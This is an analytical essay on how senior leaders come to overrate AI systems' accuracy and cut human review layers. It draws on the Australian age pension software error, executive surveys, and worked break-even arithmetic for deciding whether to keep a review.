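# Leadership overconfidence in AI accuracy and the loss of internal oversight

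## Review layers, accuracy and overconfidence

Many organisations now use software to make or draft decisions that employees used to make, such as whether to pay a benefit, approve a loan or accept a piece of computer code. Most also employ people to check at least some of the results. If senior managers overestimate the software's accuracy, they may see these checks as wasteful and cut them. Sometimes they are right to cut a check, because one that finds almost no errors can cost more than it saves. This section uses benefit claims to explain the terms needed to tell justified cuts from mistaken ones, because welfare agencies check claims in many ways.

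A *review layer* is a step at which someone can check a decision made by another person or a program, and stop or change it. A system's *error rate* is the share of its decisions that are wrong in actual use. The *catch rate* is the share of those errors that a reviewer finds and corrects.

### One claim and the people who check it

Suppose a woman of 67 applies for a pension. Her claim may pass through six stages, although few claims meet all of them.

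| Stage | What the people there see | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|
| System output | Nothing yet: the program works from the data on the form | Only what the programmers wrote a rule against |
| Case reviewer | Her file and the calculated result | This decision, before any money moves |
| Quality sampling | A selection of finished cases, examined again in depth | Usually nothing in advance; they can correct the sampled cases and estimate an error rate |
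| Risk or compliance function | Error figures, complaints, incident reports | A procedure or a software release, if management agrees |
| Internal audit | Any record, including how the other checks work | Nothing directly; they report and recommend |
| Appeal | Her case, with her own evidence | This decision, if she objects to it |

Australia's age pension, which had 2.67 million recipients in June 2025, shows how these stages work on a large scale. Services Australia, the agency that pays them, relies on a computer system more than 40 years old to apply the means test and calculate each fortnightly payment. In January 2026 the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) published an audit of the scheme. Its findings can be used to trace one software error past each group of checkers.

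The error affected people who moved to the age pension from another benefit. The agency already held details of their superannuation (retirement savings), but the system left those savings out of the means test, so some people received too much. The fault probably dates from a software release in June 2010. Engineers fixed it in December 2022, and the agency then counted 175,032 affected recipients.

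Case officers were the first people who could have noticed the error. They had the file and could put a claim on hold, but they had no way of knowing that the figure was wrong. In its January 2025 review, the agency acknowledged that it had trained staff to trust the system's calculations and given them little training in doing the sums by hand. Sterz and colleagues argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) that a person can oversee a system effectively only if they have causal power (the means to intervene), epistemic access (knowing enough to recognise the problem), self-control, and fitting intentions, which include a willingness to make the effort. The pension officers could intervene, but they lacked the epistemic access to tell when they should.

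Officers in that position are prone to *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. Reviewers still have to decide how much checking is enough, because redoing everything saves no work. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked psychologists and computer scientists to oversee an AI system that graded student tests. Participants had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every test anyway and found the approach ineffective and frustrating.

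Services Australia's quality reviewers also did not identify the superannuation error in any sample between 2010 and 2022. Each year they select pensioners (10,764 over the three years to June 2024), recheck their income, assets and relationships, and work out what each should have received. One likely reason they missed the error is that nobody independently recalculated payments at scale, and a reviewer who puts a claim back through the same software will get the same wrong answer.

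The risk managers' plan for 2023–24, a year after the fix, listed incorrect payments caused by IT errors as a risk. Their measures against it were fraud detection, compliance work, staff training and customer education, but not regular software testing. Internal auditors had come closer to identifying the problem in August 2019, when they warned that the agency lacked adequate means of detecting errors in software already in use and depended heavily on staff and claimants to report them. They were right, but their warning could not by itself stop the payments, and the fault continued for another three years.

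That left claimants to catch errors. Those who receive too much have little reason to appeal, and those who receive too little often cannot tell, since the means test is hard even for staff to understand.

### Checks before a decision and audits after it

The case officer's check is a *prior review*, which happens before the decision takes effect. Most sampling, and nearly all internal audit, is *later audit*. A prior review can spare the claimant the error altogether, but it delays everyone, including the large majority whose claims were correct. Later audit is cheaper and can reveal patterns across thousands of cases that no single file would show, but by then the claimant has gone without money she was owed or has spent money that the agency may want back.

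United States federal law requires officials to check at least half of the disability approvals made by state offices before they take effect. According to the Social Security Administration's *Annual Report on Social Security Pre-effectuation Reviews of Favorable State Disability Determinations* for fiscal 2024, reviewers examined 354,496 approvals. They returned 4.1 per cent to the state offices as deficient and expected 1.6 per cent to turn into refusals. The programme cost about $74 million, appeals included, and the agency estimates that it will save $919 million over the lifetimes of the claims, or about $12 for every dollar spent. A manager who looked only at the 1.6 per cent could easily conclude that the reviewers were achieving very little.

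This example is an imperfect comparison for AI because state officials make the decisions. The review also covers only favourable decisions, so it does nothing for an applicant whom a state office wrongly refused. The agency expects only about 3,200 of some 5,700 reversals to survive appeal. New evidence may explain some of the rest, but a review layer has an error rate of its own.

An organisation can estimate how many errors its reviewers miss by rechecking a sample of the work they passed. Without such a recheck, it knows only how many errors they found. Centrelink, the body that then paid Australian benefits, had officers check their colleagues' work before releasing it. From 2000 to 2011, staff also rechecked a representative sample of the work that had passed, under a programme known as "Check the Checking", which the Australian National Audit Office describes in an audit of Centrelink's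 quality controls.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, draw a similar distinction for AI systems. Their framework has a real-time layer, where people halt or override single outputs, and a systemic layer, where people monitor performance over many cases and retrain or redesign the system. They add a compliance layer for enforcing legal and contractual duties. They also warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but have no real ability to do so.

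If an organisation stops reviewing AI outputs before they are used but keeps its audits, it still has oversight, though it will learn about errors later. Until then, the people affected by those errors bear the consequences.

### The three lines model

Large organisations often sort these jobs using the *three lines model* of the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA). The first line is the managers and staff who do the work and own its risks, including the case officer. The second is specialists in risk, compliance and quality, who advise and challenge the first. The third is internal audit, which answers to the board instead of to management. The IIA conceded in its earlier position paper that the second line is never fully independent of management, whatever the reporting arrangements. In July 2026 it replaced that paper with a new *Statement of Position*. Mims (2026) reports in *The IIA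 Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* that the core structure is the same. AI is putting some strain on the model in banking, where regulators expect "effective challenge", meaning critical review by people with the competence, independence and standing to force changes. Risk magazine (2026) reported in July that model managers at banks expect the first line to take charge of testing AI models, which would leave much of the testing to the part of the bank that wants to use them.

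### What an accuracy figure measures

In the three years to June 2024, about 97 per cent of Australian age pension money was paid correctly, but 29.8 per cent of the pensioners in the ANAO's figures received the wrong amount. Most of the errors were small, averaging perhaps a tenth of a payment, so they had little effect on the share of money paid correctly.

An organisation can also choose which errors to count. In an earlier audit of all welfare payments in 2021–22, the ANAO estimated that 81.4 per cent of recipients received the correct amount. Services Australia's own figure was 98.9 per cent, according to YourLifeChoices' *Audit office calls out accuracy and timeliness of Centrelink payments*. The agency left out errors that began with the recipient, which accounted for most incorrect payments. That may be reasonable for judging the agency's own work, but it is wrong for deciding how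 much checking to do, since a checker might also catch a claimant's honest mistake. The auditors recommended including recipients' errors, but the agency did not agree.

The US Social Security Administration states that reviewers found no deficiency in 98.3 per cent of favourable disability insurance decisions, although they returned more than 4 per cent as deficient. The 98.3 per cent figure matches the share of decisions whose outcome stayed the same.

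The accuracy figure a manager sees for an AI system often comes from a *test set*, a collection of cases with known answers that the developers kept out of training. The score measures accuracy on cases like those, but in use the claims may come from different people, the law may have changed, and forms may arrive half completed. Performance can also worsen over time as the cases change, which engineers call model drift. The "known answers" are themselves often just past staff decisions, so a model can score very well by repeating the staff's mistakes.

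Trials in realistic conditions help reveal errors. Services Australia piloted a replacement for its calculation system in 2022, found that the new system could not assess age pensions accurately, and kept the old one. But testers can still miss a fault that affects few people, as they did with the 2010 release.

A single high accuracy figure can also hide a group of cases that mostly go wrong. Suppose that 9,800 of 10,000 claims are ordinary and 200 involve something unusual, such as a foreign pension. If the system gets 1 per cent of the ordinary claims wrong and 80 per cent of the unusual ones, it makes 98 errors on ordinary claims and 160 on unusual ones. Its overall accuracy is still 97.4 per cent. A manager who reads 100 claims at random will see about two of the unusual ones, and may reasonably attribute any errors in them to bad luck.

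### Three kinds of overconfidence

*Overconfidence* in AI here means believing a system's accuracy is higher, or better established, than the evidence supports. Psychologists have used the term in several senses, and Moore and Healy distinguished three of them in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008). They were writing about people's judgements of their own performance, so applying the distinction to a leader's judgement of a machine extends their work, though in a fairly natural way.

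*Overestimation* is thinking a performance was better than it was. Moore and Healy's example is a student who believes he got five quiz questions right when he got three. The equivalent for AI is a director who believes a system decides 97 out of 100 claims correctly when in use it gets 90 right.

*Overplacement* is an inflated view of how one compares with others, as when a student who scored lower than half the class thinks she came top. A director overplaces a system by assuming it makes fewer mistakes than the case officers when it makes just as many on the same claims. The director can make this error even while knowing the system's exact error rate, because the comparison also needs the officers' error rate, which many organisations have never measured.

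*Overprecision* is excessive certainty. When researchers ask people for a range that they are 90 per cent sure contains the right answer, the range contains it less than half the time. Suppose 4 errors are found in a pilot of 200 claims, and the director tells the board that the error rate is 2 per cent. That result is statistically compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 0.5 to 5 per cent. Even if the 2 per cent turns out to be right, the director would be overconfident in treating it as settled. Services Australia came close to this when it assured the government department responsible for pensions that its payment controls were "operating effectively" in 2023–24, although it had not tested any age pension transactions after payment that year.

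Moore and Healy also found that people tend to overestimate their own scores on hard tasks while believing that they did worse than others, and that the pattern reverses on easy tasks. This can arise without vanity, they argue, because people with imperfect information settle on an estimate between what they expected and what happened, so a poor performance looks better to them than it was. If the same holds for judgements about machines, a leader who expects a system to do well, and sees only patchy evidence of its performance, will tend to overrate it where it performs badly.

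### Fixed rules, risk scores and language models

The three kinds of system discussed here go wrong in different ways. The simplest applies fixed rules, as in Robodebt, the Australian scheme that calculated welfare debts by averaging people's annual income. If a rule is wrong, it is wrong for every case of the same type, and in principle someone could find the mistake by reading the rule. In practice this can be hard. Services Australia, for example, has no document listing the age pension rules inside its old system. A statistical risk score, such as the one Dutch officials used to select childcare benefit claims for checking, uses past cases to estimate how likely a new case is to have a problem. Even a good score will be wrong about many individuals, and a score built on skewed records will be wrong more often about some groups than others. Language models, the newest kind, can read a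 whole file, weigh the letters in it and draft a decision with reasons. Their mistakes are harder to predict from the type of case, and can come with a fluent explanation.

Current language models are also far more capable than the systems behind the Australian and Dutch scandals. A leader may well be right that such a model decides more claims correctly than the average case officer, but that does not by itself make the officers' review unnecessary. Suppose that, in the example of 10,000 claims, reviewers had been catching 140 of the 160 errors in the unusual group and none of the 98 others, so that 118 wrong decisions reached claimants. A new model then halves the errors on ordinary claims to 49 but does no better on the unusual ones, which raises overall accuracy to 97.9 per cent. If the agency removes the reviewers because of that improvement, 209 wrong decisions will reach claimants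 instead of 118.

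## How senior leaders come to overrate a system's accuracy

Chief executives seldom measure a system's error rate themselves. They judge its accuracy from the seller's figures, demonstrations, their own use of chatbots and what their staff report, while investors and competitors give them reasons to hope that the system works. Any of these influences can lead them to overestimate its accuracy. The evidence is better for some of these influences than for others, and much of it comes from surveys by companies that sell AI or tools for controlling it.

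### Vendors' figures and benchmarks

Developers call the answers they test a system against the *ground truth*, but these answers can be quite doubtful. Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021), in *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, followed managers at a major US hospital as they evaluated five machine-learning tools. All five had scored well on the standard measures, with labels from qualified experts, but none met expectations when the managers tried them in practice.

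When the managers looked for the reason, they began to question the labels. An expert who labels a scan for a data set has to give one answer, but when treating a patient, the same expert might compare earlier scans, ask a colleague or wait to see how the illness develops. The tools had learned the experts' answers but not the methods experts use when they are unsure, and testing the tools against the same sort of labels could not show what was missing. This was one hospital, and the tools are now old, but doubtful labels are a problem for newer systems too. The managers avoided overconfidence because they first tried the tools on their own work, a safeguard missing when a leader buys a tool on the strength of its published score.

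Comparing vendors can add to the overestimate. Suppose ten companies offer systems that are all right 90 per cent of the time, and each company tests its own on 200 cases. The scores will vary by luck, and the best of the ten will typically be about 93 per cent. A buyer who picks the top scorer will expect about three points more than the system can deliver, even if all ten vendors were honest. Companies that build their own systems can also overrate them, as Zillow did with its house valuations.

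For general-purpose language models, leaders are more likely to see scores on benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) give several reasons why models do better on benchmarks than at work. Test designers often set the difficulty by what earlier AI could do, without measuring how people do on the same tasks. They also favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train their models specifically to do well on the tests.

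Epoch AI, the research group the three write for, also merges many benchmarks into a single index. The index is convenient for a busy executive, but it averages over different skills. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ranked first on the index with 166 points, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. On software engineering alone, Astra trailed by 164 to 167. A head of engineering who relied on the overall ranking would have picked the weaker model for the job.

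### Demonstrations and leaders' own use

A sales demonstration is a very small sample, and the seller picks it. Even if the seller picked cases at random, a system that gets one in ten wrong would get through ten cases without a mistake about 35 per cent of the time. Rehearsed cases show the audience that the system can do the task, but not how often it fails.

Technology companies that sell AI can also use their own staffing decisions to demonstrate what it can do. Work Forward's *The Self-Fulfilling AI Layoff Prophecy*, an article in a management newsletter, suggests that companies spending tens of billions on AI need proof that it saves money, and that they provide it by laying off their own employees. Executives at other companies who treat those layoffs as evidence of AI's accuracy may be relying on marketing.

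Senior leaders often have little direct experience of AI. In February, Fortune (2026) reported on a National Bureau of Economic Research study of 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About two-thirds used AI, but for only about an hour and a half a week. An executive can be impressed by a model in that time but probably can't learn where it fails. Executives who ask for a summary of a long report usually want to avoid reading it, so they are badly placed to notice the summary's errors. According to ITPro's *Execs are happy to let AI make decisions for them*, the software company Pegasystems found that virtually all business leaders claimed to understand AI well, although two-thirds could not pick out an accurate description of generative AI.

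*Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025), published in the *Harvard Business Review*, describes an experiment that gives some idea of how consulting a chatbot affects confidence. Nearly 300 managers and executives looked at a recent chart of the share price of Nvidia, the chip maker whose stock had soared with the demand for AI, and each privately forecast the price one month ahead. The researchers then randomly assigned them either to discuss the question in small groups or to consult ChatGPT, in which case they were not allowed to talk to colleagues. Everyone then made a second forecast.

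The two groups started from similar forecasts, but the ChatGPT users raised theirs by about $5.11 on average, while the people who talked to each other lowered theirs by about $2.20 (Çelebi, 2025, *AI made executives worse at stock picking*). The ChatGPT users also became more likely to give a forecast with decimals, which the researchers treated as a sign of overconfidence and which is close to what Moore and Healy call overprecision. Such forecasts became rarer among those who talked to peers. A month later, the ChatGPT users' second forecasts proved less accurate than their first, whereas discussion had made the other group's forecasts more accurate.

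The accuracy result is the weakest finding, because everyone forecast the same volatile share over a single month. If Nvidia had jumped, the optimistic forecasts would have looked accurate. The shifts in optimism and precision are more solid because they do not depend on what the price did afterwards. However, one group used ChatGPT while the other talked to peers, and those conversations may have calmed people down, whatever effect ChatGPT had on the first group. The researchers suggest several causes, including the authority of a detailed and confident answer and a model that extended Nvidia's past rise into the future, but their design cannot separate them.

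Some independent evidence supports the last of these causes. Chen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, asked language models to forecast stock returns from past returns and price charts. The models extended trends too far and were too optimistic, and their confidence intervals were too narrow. Better prompts only modestly reduced the tendency to extrapolate, according to Markus' Academy's *ChatGPT's Stock Return Biases* (2026), a summary of a talk by Green. Both sources report on models older than those now on sale.

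More fundamentally, the experiment asked executives to forecast a share price and did not test how accurate they thought ChatGPT was. Its results suggest that consulting a chatbot can make managers overconfident in a forecast. Managers who ask a chatbot whether a plan to automate claims will work may well become overconfident too, but that is an extrapolation.

### Distance from the cases that fail

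Good reviewers can make a system look better than it is. Suppose a system gets 10 per cent of cases wrong and reviewers correct four-fifths of those errors. Customers and senior managers then see mistakes in only 2 per cent of cases. Unless somebody counts the corrections and reports them upward, a director can easily conclude that the software is 98 per cent accurate and that the reviewers have little to do.

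Senior leaders do hear about some AI failures. *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a poll of 3,221 executives at large organisations in six European countries, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. IBM, which sells AI systems and tools for governing them, commissioned the poll. Four in five respondents said that an AI-related incident had reached their board or senior leadership in the previous year, and 40 per cent of those organisations changed their AI policy or framework in response. The rest may have been complacent or may already have had a sound policy. A board learns from an incident report that something went wrong, but usually not how often, so it can dismiss a common failure as a fluke or panic over a rare one.

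### What surveys of executives' trust measure

Workiva, which sells software for financial reporting and audit, polled 2,272 professionals in finance, risk and sustainability in May 2026, including 847 top executives. Its *One in Four Executives Say AI Errors Have Reached External Audiences* (2026) reports that 84 per cent of the executives were at least somewhat confident that AI output in an annual report would be accurate without human review. Yet 26 per cent said that internal audits had detected AI errors that reached outsiders or the board.

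Accounting Today's *84% of execs trust AI is accurate* divides the 84 per cent into 45 per cent who were very confident and 39 per cent who were only somewhat confident, and judges their confidence probably false. But the 84 per cent are easier to reconcile with the 26 per cent who answered yes to the second question, about errors, than that judgement implies. A large company may produce thousands of documents with AI, and a single error among them would justify a yes. Some of the 26 per cent may also not have been confident in AI's accuracy. If the same executives answered both questions, anywhere from 10 to 26 per cent of them could be in both groups.

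Another Workiva result is harder to explain away. Only 11 per cent of executives believed their data was good enough for AI use. On the same assumption, at least 73 per cent were confident in unreviewed output but did not consider their data good enough to produce it. Workiva's chief accounting officer, Junko Swain, told Accounting Today that executives might feel confident about AI in the abstract and less so about their own organisation. If she is right, the 84 per cent figure is a poor guide to how many executives would dismiss their reviewers.

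If distance from failures makes people more confident in AI, those nearer the work should trust it less. Workiva's figures show a small difference in that direction. FM magazine's *AI errors and poor data quality fuel investor scrutiny* reports that 76 per cent of practitioners were confident, compared with 84 per cent of executives. These practitioners work in fields such as finance, law and risk, so they are close to the documents but are not necessarily technical staff. A survey by TeamViewer, which sells remote-access software, offers a more direct comparison. ITPro reports that more than six in ten executives would trust AI to make decisions without human oversight, compared with four in ten IT decision makers and only three in ten of those in Britain.

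IT staff may be too cautious, especially if they expect to be blamed when a system fails. Part of the gap in confidence between them and senior leaders may also come from how companies choose leaders rather than from anything about AI. Verousis (2025), in *Credit ratings are a key mechanism to moderate CEO overconfidence*, observes that overconfident people often do better in job interviews, particularly for top leadership roles. Leaders chosen this way will be surer than their staff about most things.

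Surveys by several other vendors, some of them collected by Accounting Today, show the same pattern of high confidence alongside frequent errors. OneStream, which sells finance software, found that 79 per cent of executives thought their data governance could support AI on a large scale, while 61 per cent second-guessed their data at least once a month. Parseur, which sells tools for extracting data from documents, found that 88 per cent of US business leaders were confident in the data feeding their AI and analytics systems, although 69 per cent of them at least sometimes found errors in data taken from documents. The compliance firm Schellman surveyed 525 AI governance professionals and found that three-quarters believed they could pass an AI compliance audit. Corporate Compliance Insights' *26% of Execs Say Audit Has Caught Public-Facing AI Mistake* (2026) reports that only 27 per cent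 called their governance mature, operational and continuously monitored.

Each of these firms sells a remedy for the problem it found and chose the survey questions, though the answers may still be honest. Some polls are also too small to be informative. The Next Web's *75% of C-suite leaders say agentic AI lives up to the hype* reports on a survey with 29 respondents. The main difficulty is that a poll of any size can detect overconfidence only if it compares executives' opinions of their company's system with that system's measured error rate.

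### Pressure from investors and rivals

Workiva also polled 367 institutional investors about how they judge the return on AI spending. FM magazine reports that 40 per cent track the percentage of tasks a company completes without human intervention. A company can raise that percentage by removing reviewers, even if its system is inaccurate. The same investors also give companies a reason to be accurate, since 89 per cent worry about the accuracy of AI-generated information in company disclosures and nearly half look for errors. But a chief executive can show them a smaller payroll next quarter, while the errors may take years to appear.

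Work Forward cites a survey of 604 chief executives by the consultancy BCG, in which half believed that keeping their job depended on getting AI right by 2026. An analysis of public companies in Fortune (2026) found that announcements of AI-related job cuts rise along with announcements of AI investment. It attributes this to managers needing to show a return on heavy spending, which they can do quickly by cutting staff. Some companies began layoffs before they invested, to free up capital, so they cannot have based the decision on how well the new system performed.

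This kind of pressure can produce overconfidence by discouraging people from asking for evidence. The consultancy EY surveyed 202 senior decision-makers at large US public companies (Neely, 2026, *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey*). Among companies testing or using AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), 47 per cent admitted to having bypassed governance at some point to meet a deadline. Among organisations that put their systems through a formal assurance review, 92 per cent found problems, and the reviews changed decisions about deployment. EY sells such reviews, so it has an interest in reporting a high figure. Still, leaders who skip the review keep a good opinion of the system partly because nobody has looked for its faults.

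### Cuts made ahead of the evidence

In December 2025, Thomas Davenport, a professor who has written widely on business analytics, and Laks Srinivasan surveyed 1,006 senior executives in 11 countries about AI and jobs. *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI's Potential—Not Its Performance* (Davenport and Srinivasan, 2026) states their conclusion in its title. According to the figures Work Forward quotes, 39 per cent had made low to moderate headcount cuts in anticipation of AI, and another 21 per cent had made large ones. A further 29 per cent were hiring fewer people for the same reason. Only 2 per cent had made large cuts because of AI they had already put into use.

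Faisal Hoque's *AI Transformation Requires Redesigning Work, Not Cutting Roles* compares that 2 per cent with the 60 per cent who had cut staff or reduced hiring in connection with AI, but the 60 per cent includes small cuts. The ratio is still about ten to one for large cuts alone, which 21 per cent had made in anticipation and 2 per cent after implementation. The survey's publisher, the Return on AI Institute, also has a commercial connection. HRTech Cube's *Study* identifies it as a research partner of Scaled Agile, which sells training in ways of organising work.

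HCAMag's *Employers warned against workforce cuts based on AI's potential* quotes the report's advice not to base workforce decisions on AI potential "that hasn't been proven yet". An executive who cuts jobs in anticipation of better AI does not necessarily overrate the current system. She may know that it makes too many mistakes and expect the next version to make fewer. But if she removes the reviewers now, she is relying on accuracy that nobody can yet measure. The published figures also don't show how many of the people who lost their jobs did any checking.

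Academics and Federal Reserve economists surveyed 734 executives for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) and found that they expected only small declines in employment from AI in the near term. *CFOs admit privately that AI layoffs will be 9x higher this year* (Angelo, 2026) describes an earlier version, in which 44 per cent of chief financial officers planned some AI-related job cuts, amounting to about 0.4 per cent of jobs across the US economy. The researchers also found that executives perceived larger productivity gains than the data showed. This may be overconfidence, but the researchers think it more likely that the revenue has yet to arrive.

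### AI as a pretext

An executive who says that AI has made employees unnecessary may not believe it. The newsletter Work Forward quotes the *Financial Times* writer Robert Armstrong, who argues that blaming AI for layoffs sounds better than admitting to shrinking profit margins and is politically safer than blaming tariffs. The newsletter also cites two Google economists, Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet, who point out that half of the job losses some researchers attribute to AI had appeared by June 2023, about six months after ChatGPT's launch. They find it implausible that companies across the economy had redesigned their work around the technology by then.

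The research firm Gartner surveyed 350 executives at companies with revenue of at least $1 billion. Of those whose companies had piloted AI or other autonomous technology, 80 per cent reported workforce reductions. But Fortune (2026), covering the survey, reported that many companies had cut staff regardless of AI adoption. A leader who sincerely trusted a system would probably cut mainly where it was doing the work.

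Leaders can also have mixed motives for cutting jobs. The payments company Block cut more than 4,000 jobs in February 2026, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, attributed the cuts to AI. Hoque notes that Dorsey presented them as a bet on where the technology was heading and attributed some to overhiring during the pandemic. Outsiders cannot tell from this how accurate Dorsey thought the current systems were. A company's private conduct would be better evidence, such as whether its leaders asked for error rates before deciding and what they did when the rates were bad.

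How to prevent this depends on the leader's motive. Showing leaders the system's error rate may change their minds if they sincerely overrate its accuracy, but is unlikely to if they wanted the savings anyway. In that case, only someone with the power to block the cut will make a difference.

### Have the optimists been wrong?

Although leaders can be too optimistic about a system's accuracy, forecasts of AI progress in general have mostly been too pessimistic over the past two years. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events) and the general public had greatly underestimated progress. AI experts did better, but their forecasts were also too low. Todd had been more bullish than most. He predicted that AI would solve 32 per cent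 of FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it had solved 94 per cent by September.

Todd found that leaders of companies that develop AI were the only group that was mostly too optimistic, and only slightly so. His finding does not cover the executives who buy AI, so it is weak evidence of whether a bank or a benefits agency judges its own system correctly. It is still a reason not to dismiss developers' predictions as sales talk, though many buyers think dismissing them is prudent. A leader who did so in early 2025 would have badly underestimated what the models of 2026 can do.

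Some forecasts were accurate. In a set of predictions for 2025 that Epoch AI checked, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 per cent and the actual result was 40.7. Forecasters were also fairly close on tests of computer use and software engineering, but their forecast for a cybersecurity test was 20 points too low. They did reasonably well over that one year, and Todd's larger misses come mostly from the period after it.

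Epoch has also tested whether models can do its own staff's work, which is closer to what a leader needs to know before removing a review. The tasks include graphic design and planning research projects, and staff grade the results by hand against the standard they expect of a colleague. In October, the best two models averaged 65 per cent. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a repeat of the exercise in November with six newer models, none of which met the standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65 per cent, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. The two roughly tie on Epoch's benchmark index, so an executive who relied on it would have had no reason to expect a difference.

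These are one organisation's tasks, and research is harder to automate than much office work. A model that cannot plan a research project to Epoch's standard may still sort invoices better than any clerk. The results are also improving fast. Only a month earlier, Fable 5.2's predecessor was one of the two models that scored 65 per cent. Todd and Hong can therefore both be right. Models have improved faster than nearly everyone expected, and the best can still fall short on a particular job when a manager assigns it.

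Todd's rule of thumb for the delay is that whatever AI leaders said would happen in six months tended to happen in six to 18. If a developer promises in January that its system will handle a job by July, the rule suggests it will do so between that July and the next. A company that dismisses its reviewers on the promised date could go a year without them before the system is as accurate as it expected.

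## The arithmetic of removing a review

A review is worth keeping if the errors it stops would cost more than the review. That depends on several quantities besides the system's accuracy, and a leader who misjudges one of them can remove a valuable review in good faith.

### The break-even rule

Suppose a reviewer looks at each of a system's decisions before it takes effect. Let *e* be the system's error rate and *c* the reviewer's catch rate. If each wrong decision that gets through causes a loss of *L*, the review prevents an average loss of *e* × *c* × *L* per decision.

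The reviewer's time costs *r* for every decision, right or wrong. Reviewers also make mistakes of their own. Of the share 1 − *e* of decisions that were correct, they wrongly overturn a share *f*, at a cost of *M* each time. An organisation should therefore keep the review when

e·c·L > r + (1 − e)·f·M

If reviewers never overturn a correct decision, *f* is zero and the break-even error rate is *r* divided by *c* × *L*. If they also catch every error, it is *r* divided by *L*. The American statistician W. Edwards Deming proposed much the same criterion for factories in 1986. Baudin (2017) explains that Deming considered inspecting samples of incoming parts wasteful and offered a tipping point between inspecting nothing and inspecting everything. His criterion assumes that somebody keeps monitoring the production process, because last month's low defect rate justifies ending inspection only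 if the rate stays low.

The rule does not include the error rate of the people who used to make the decisions, so a claim like Meta's, that its AI makes fewer mistakes than people, cannot settle whether to keep a review.

### A million invented decisions

The following numbers are invented. An agency makes a million decisions a year, and reviewing each one costs $4. Reviewers catch 60 per cent of errors and never overturn a correct decision. Each uncaught error costs $800. The break-even error rate is then 4 ÷ (0.6 × 800), or about 0.83 per cent.

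The agency's director believes the system gets 0.5 per cent of decisions wrong. At that rate, the agency's $4 million a year of reviews prevents $2.4 million of losses, so she removes the review and expects to gain $1.6 million a year. Her arithmetic is correct, but if her estimate of *e* is wrong and the true error rate is 3 per cent, the reviewers were preventing $14.4 million of losses, and removing them costs $10.4 million a year more than it saves.

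She could also go wrong by being too certain. The expected loss rises in proportion to the error rate, so if she is unsure of the rate, she should use the average of the rates she thinks possible, weighted by their probability. Suppose she thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the rate is 0.5 per cent and a 20 per cent chance that it is 3 per cent. The average is 1 per cent, which is above break-even, so she should keep the review even though the rate is probably only 0.5 per cent. With these two rates, about a 13 per cent chance of the higher one is enough to justify keeping the review.

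Reviewers also make mistakes, which weakens the case for keeping the review. If they wrongly overturn 0.5 per cent of correct decisions, and each mistake costs $200, the break-even error rate rises from 0.83 to about 1.04 per cent. At a true error rate of 3 per cent, the review is still well worth its cost.

The answer also depends on whose losses the director counts. Suppose $700 of the $800 falls on claimants and $100 on the agency. If the agency counted only its own losses, it would break even at an error rate of 6.7 per cent, so removing the review would save it money even at 3 per cent. A director who knew the true error rate might still remove the review for this reason, without being overconfident.

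### How much evidence the belief needs

To justify removing the review, the director needs reason to think that the error rate is below 0.83 per cent. She might have experts recheck a random sample of *n* decisions. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance that they find no errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*, so finding no errors rules out higher rates with 95 per cent confidence. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the 3/*n* formula to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication and might conclude that it never happened. The formula works well for samples of more than 30.

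A hundred cases without an error can therefore rule out only rates above about 3 per cent, a rate that would cost the agency $10.4 million. The director needs about 360 error-free cases to rule out a rate of 0.83 per cent. These figures assume that the experts catch every error. If they catch only 60 per cent, as the ordinary reviewers do, 360 cases in which they find no error rule out only rates above 1.4 per cent.

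Even a good system will often fail such a test. If the true error rate is 0.5 per cent, a sample of 360 cases has about an 84 per cent chance of containing at least one error, and the director then needs a larger sample. She needs about 2,200 cases for a better-than-even chance of showing that the rate is below 0.83 per cent. At $40 each, ten times the cost of an ordinary review, those rechecks would cost $88,000, which is small compared with either the possible saving or the possible loss.

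The sample has to be much larger if the director is worried about an unusual group, such as the claimants with foreign pensions in the earlier example. If they make up 2 per cent of cases, she needs about 18,000 random cases to include 360 of them. She can sample the group directly if she knows which claims belong to it, but she may not know which kind of claim will cause trouble.

The 95 per cent standard is only a convention, and a leader can reasonably act on weaker evidence when being wrong costs little. In this example, wrongly keeping the review costs $1.6 million a year and wrongly removing it costs $10.4 million, so it makes sense to ask for strong evidence before removing it.

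### Why an accurate fraud detector can mostly accuse the innocent

An overall error rate can be particularly misleading when a system looks for something rare. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1,000 of 100,000 claims are fraudulent. Software flags 90 per cent of the fraudulent claims (900) and 2 per cent of the honest ones (1,980). It has classified 97.9 per cent of all claims correctly, but 69 per cent of the claims it flags are honest.

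The result depends heavily on the *base rate*, the share of claims that really are fraudulent. If only 100 of the 100,000 claims were fraudulent, the same software would flag 90 of them and 1,998 honest ones. Its overall accuracy would rise slightly, to 98 per cent, while the share of flagged claims that were honest would rise to 96 per cent. An agency deciding whether to check flags before acting on them should use the error rate among flagged claims in the break-even rule, because the overall error rate of 2 per cent would make the check look far less useful than it is.

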